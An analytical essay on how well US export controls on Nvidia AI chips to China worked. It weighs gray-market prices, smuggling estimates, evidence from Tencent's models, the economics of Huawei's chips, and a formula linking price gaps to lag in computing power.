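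The premium on a B300 server was only about 12 percent at the time, which did not suggest a severe shortage. This may be consistent with McGuire's account if the biggest companies mostly stayed out of the gray market. They would have rented abroad or gone without, so their unmet demand would not have raised the price of smuggled servers. If so, the gray-market premium measures what smaller buyers wanted. The fivefold price rise over the next year fits McGuire's forecast of a worsening shortage, although demand and Beijing's own restrictions also contributed to the rise.

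Quantities support his reading better. Before the controls, China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue. He assumes Nvidia made 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, and the same share of those would be 0.9 to 1.1 million. By Epoch's median estimate, smugglers brought in a quarter to a third of that number, and the chips that arrived legally were mostly H20s, which have less than a sixth of an H200's processing power. But at the top of Epoch's range, smugglers would have brought in 67 to 83 percent of that number. The controls would then have raised the cost of computing power more than they reduced its quantity.

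IFP calculated how much a small amount of smuggling would weaken the controls. It projected that in 2026 American chipmakers would plan to produce chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s, of which the United States would get three quarters, or 5.17 million. Chinese makers would produce the equivalent of 167,000. With no exports and no smuggling, the American advantage in new computing power would be 31 to 1. If smugglers took 4 percent of the planned American chips, or 276,000, to China, it would have 443,000 and the advantage would fall to 11.7 to 1. Controls can therefore leave China far behind and still lose much of their effect to smuggling. The projection counts only chips acquired that year and leaves out computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad.

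McGuire and IFP both oppose selling stronger chips to China, and they seem to have misjudged the Chinese government. McGuire called its refusal to import H20s almost certainly a negotiating tactic, and IFP expected such limits to be short-lived or to narrow. The US then approved sales of the better H200, but in August 2026 Nvidia told investors that China was restricting those sales too.

### Does availability show that they fail?

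Two years earlier, *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) had argued that hardware controls were futile. Its main case was Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released with its training code in November 2024 and said it had trained on H20s. The paper showed that an outsider could have worked out much of this from the code. The code uses a communication library that runs only on Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and a fast connection between GPUs that Nvidia reserves for data-center models.

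They also found that Tencent had used A100s for an image model, and that a team apparently linked to Tencent had used H100s for a model that generates game worlds. They concluded that the controls failed both because restricted chips still got through and because better software let companies train good models on weaker chips. Hunyuan-Large, for example, activates only part of its network for each piece of text, which saves a great deal of computing.

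This is good evidence that restricted chips were in use, but not that they were plentiful. The game-world experiments used one server of eight H100s. The H20 was legal at the time, so Tencent's use of it is a sign that the threshold was too loose, and Washington tightened it five months later. Gupta and colleagues rated the H20 at three quarters of the H100's performance. By McGuire's measure, total processing performance, it is closer to a sixth, so Tencent probably needed several times as many chips.

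Another weakness of the argument from software is that American developers can use the same techniques and, with more chips, build larger models. Gupta and colleagues note that American university labs, which are also short of chips, already use these techniques.

Their reading fit 2024 prices fairly well, since hardware premiums were shrinking and some restricted GPUs rented for less in China than in the United States. It fits badly for December 2026, when resellers in Shenzhen could not deliver a B300 server even at five times its price a year before. Availability depended on how hard the United States and Nvidia tried to stop the trade, and it fell when they tried harder.

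### Do high prices pay for Huawei?

Huang argued against tight controls in December, telling lawmakers that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its domestic industry and that Nvidia should be free to compete within national security limits. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, a Business Times opinion article, calls this the strongest argument left on his side. If the controls give Huawei a protected home market, the high prices of 2026 may be financing the chips that will replace Nvidia's.

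Smugglers and brokers, not Huawei, collect the premium on smuggled chips. Huawei gains indirectly, because customers who can't afford a B300 will pay more for an Ascend. If Huawei sells a million chips a year and the shortage lets it charge $5,000 more for each, it earns an extra $5 billion, which is more than the central estimate of the whole smuggling premium in 2025. This would give China more chips only if Huawei could use the money to increase production.

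IFP thinks China can't quickly make up for restricted GPUs with its own chips, because the United States and its allies also restrict chipmaking equipment. It cites estimates that 5 to 20 percent of the Ascend chips made in China are usable, against perhaps 60 to 80 percent of Blackwells. All known teardowns of Huawei's AI chips had found processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Grunewald and Fist counted 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025, only two of which had been trained on Chinese chips.

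That evidence is from 2025 and comes from people who favor the controls. Since then Chinese companies have rushed to buy Huawei's newer chips, as one would expect if Huang is right. But Beijing was also keeping H200s out, so Huawei would have had much of its protected market even if Washington had lifted its controls. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever the United States does. He argued that selling it chips only helps it in the meantime. Neither man is neutral, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and Nvidia wants to sell to them.

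### Price, computing power and models

People on different sides of this debate often focus on different outcomes. McGuire is mainly concerned with how much computing power Chinese firms get. Huang was talking about what Chinese models can do when he told reporters in December 2025 that the restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). Both could be right. Prices are evidence of a third outcome, what Chinese firms pay, and inferring the other two from prices takes extra assumptions.

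Suppose a Chinese developer has a fixed budget and pays the gray-market price for every chip. At a gap of 1.5, it gets two thirds of the computing power that an American company would get for the same money. McGuire puts the growth in the computing power of the largest training runs at 4.2 times a year. If the developer's computing power grows at that rate too, its lag in months is

12 × ln(price gap) / ln(4.2)

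| Price gap | Computing power for the same money | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91% | Under 1 month |
| 1.5 | 67% | 3.4 months |
| 4.7 | 21% | 13 months |

The assumption about the budget is the first to fail. No large Chinese developer is known to have bought most of its computing power at October's gap of 4.7. Many own older chips, and until November 2026 they could rent B300s abroad at close to the ordinary rate. A company that expects to earn a lot from a model may also increase its budget. The gray-market price is what the next server costs, while a developer's computing power depends on all the servers it already owns or rents.

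Inferring model quality from computing power is no more reliable. IFP itself credits DeepSeek with matching its American competitors' efficiency in 2025, and a developer that needs half as much computing for the same result can make up for a twofold gap in computing power. But a company that cannot assemble 8,000 GPUs in one place may be unable to train its next model at all, even if single servers are cheap.

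To measure how the controls affected China's computing power in 2026, analysts would need to know how many chips reached China and how many chips Chinese firms rented abroad. Epoch AI's estimate ends in December 2025, just before prices rose sharply.
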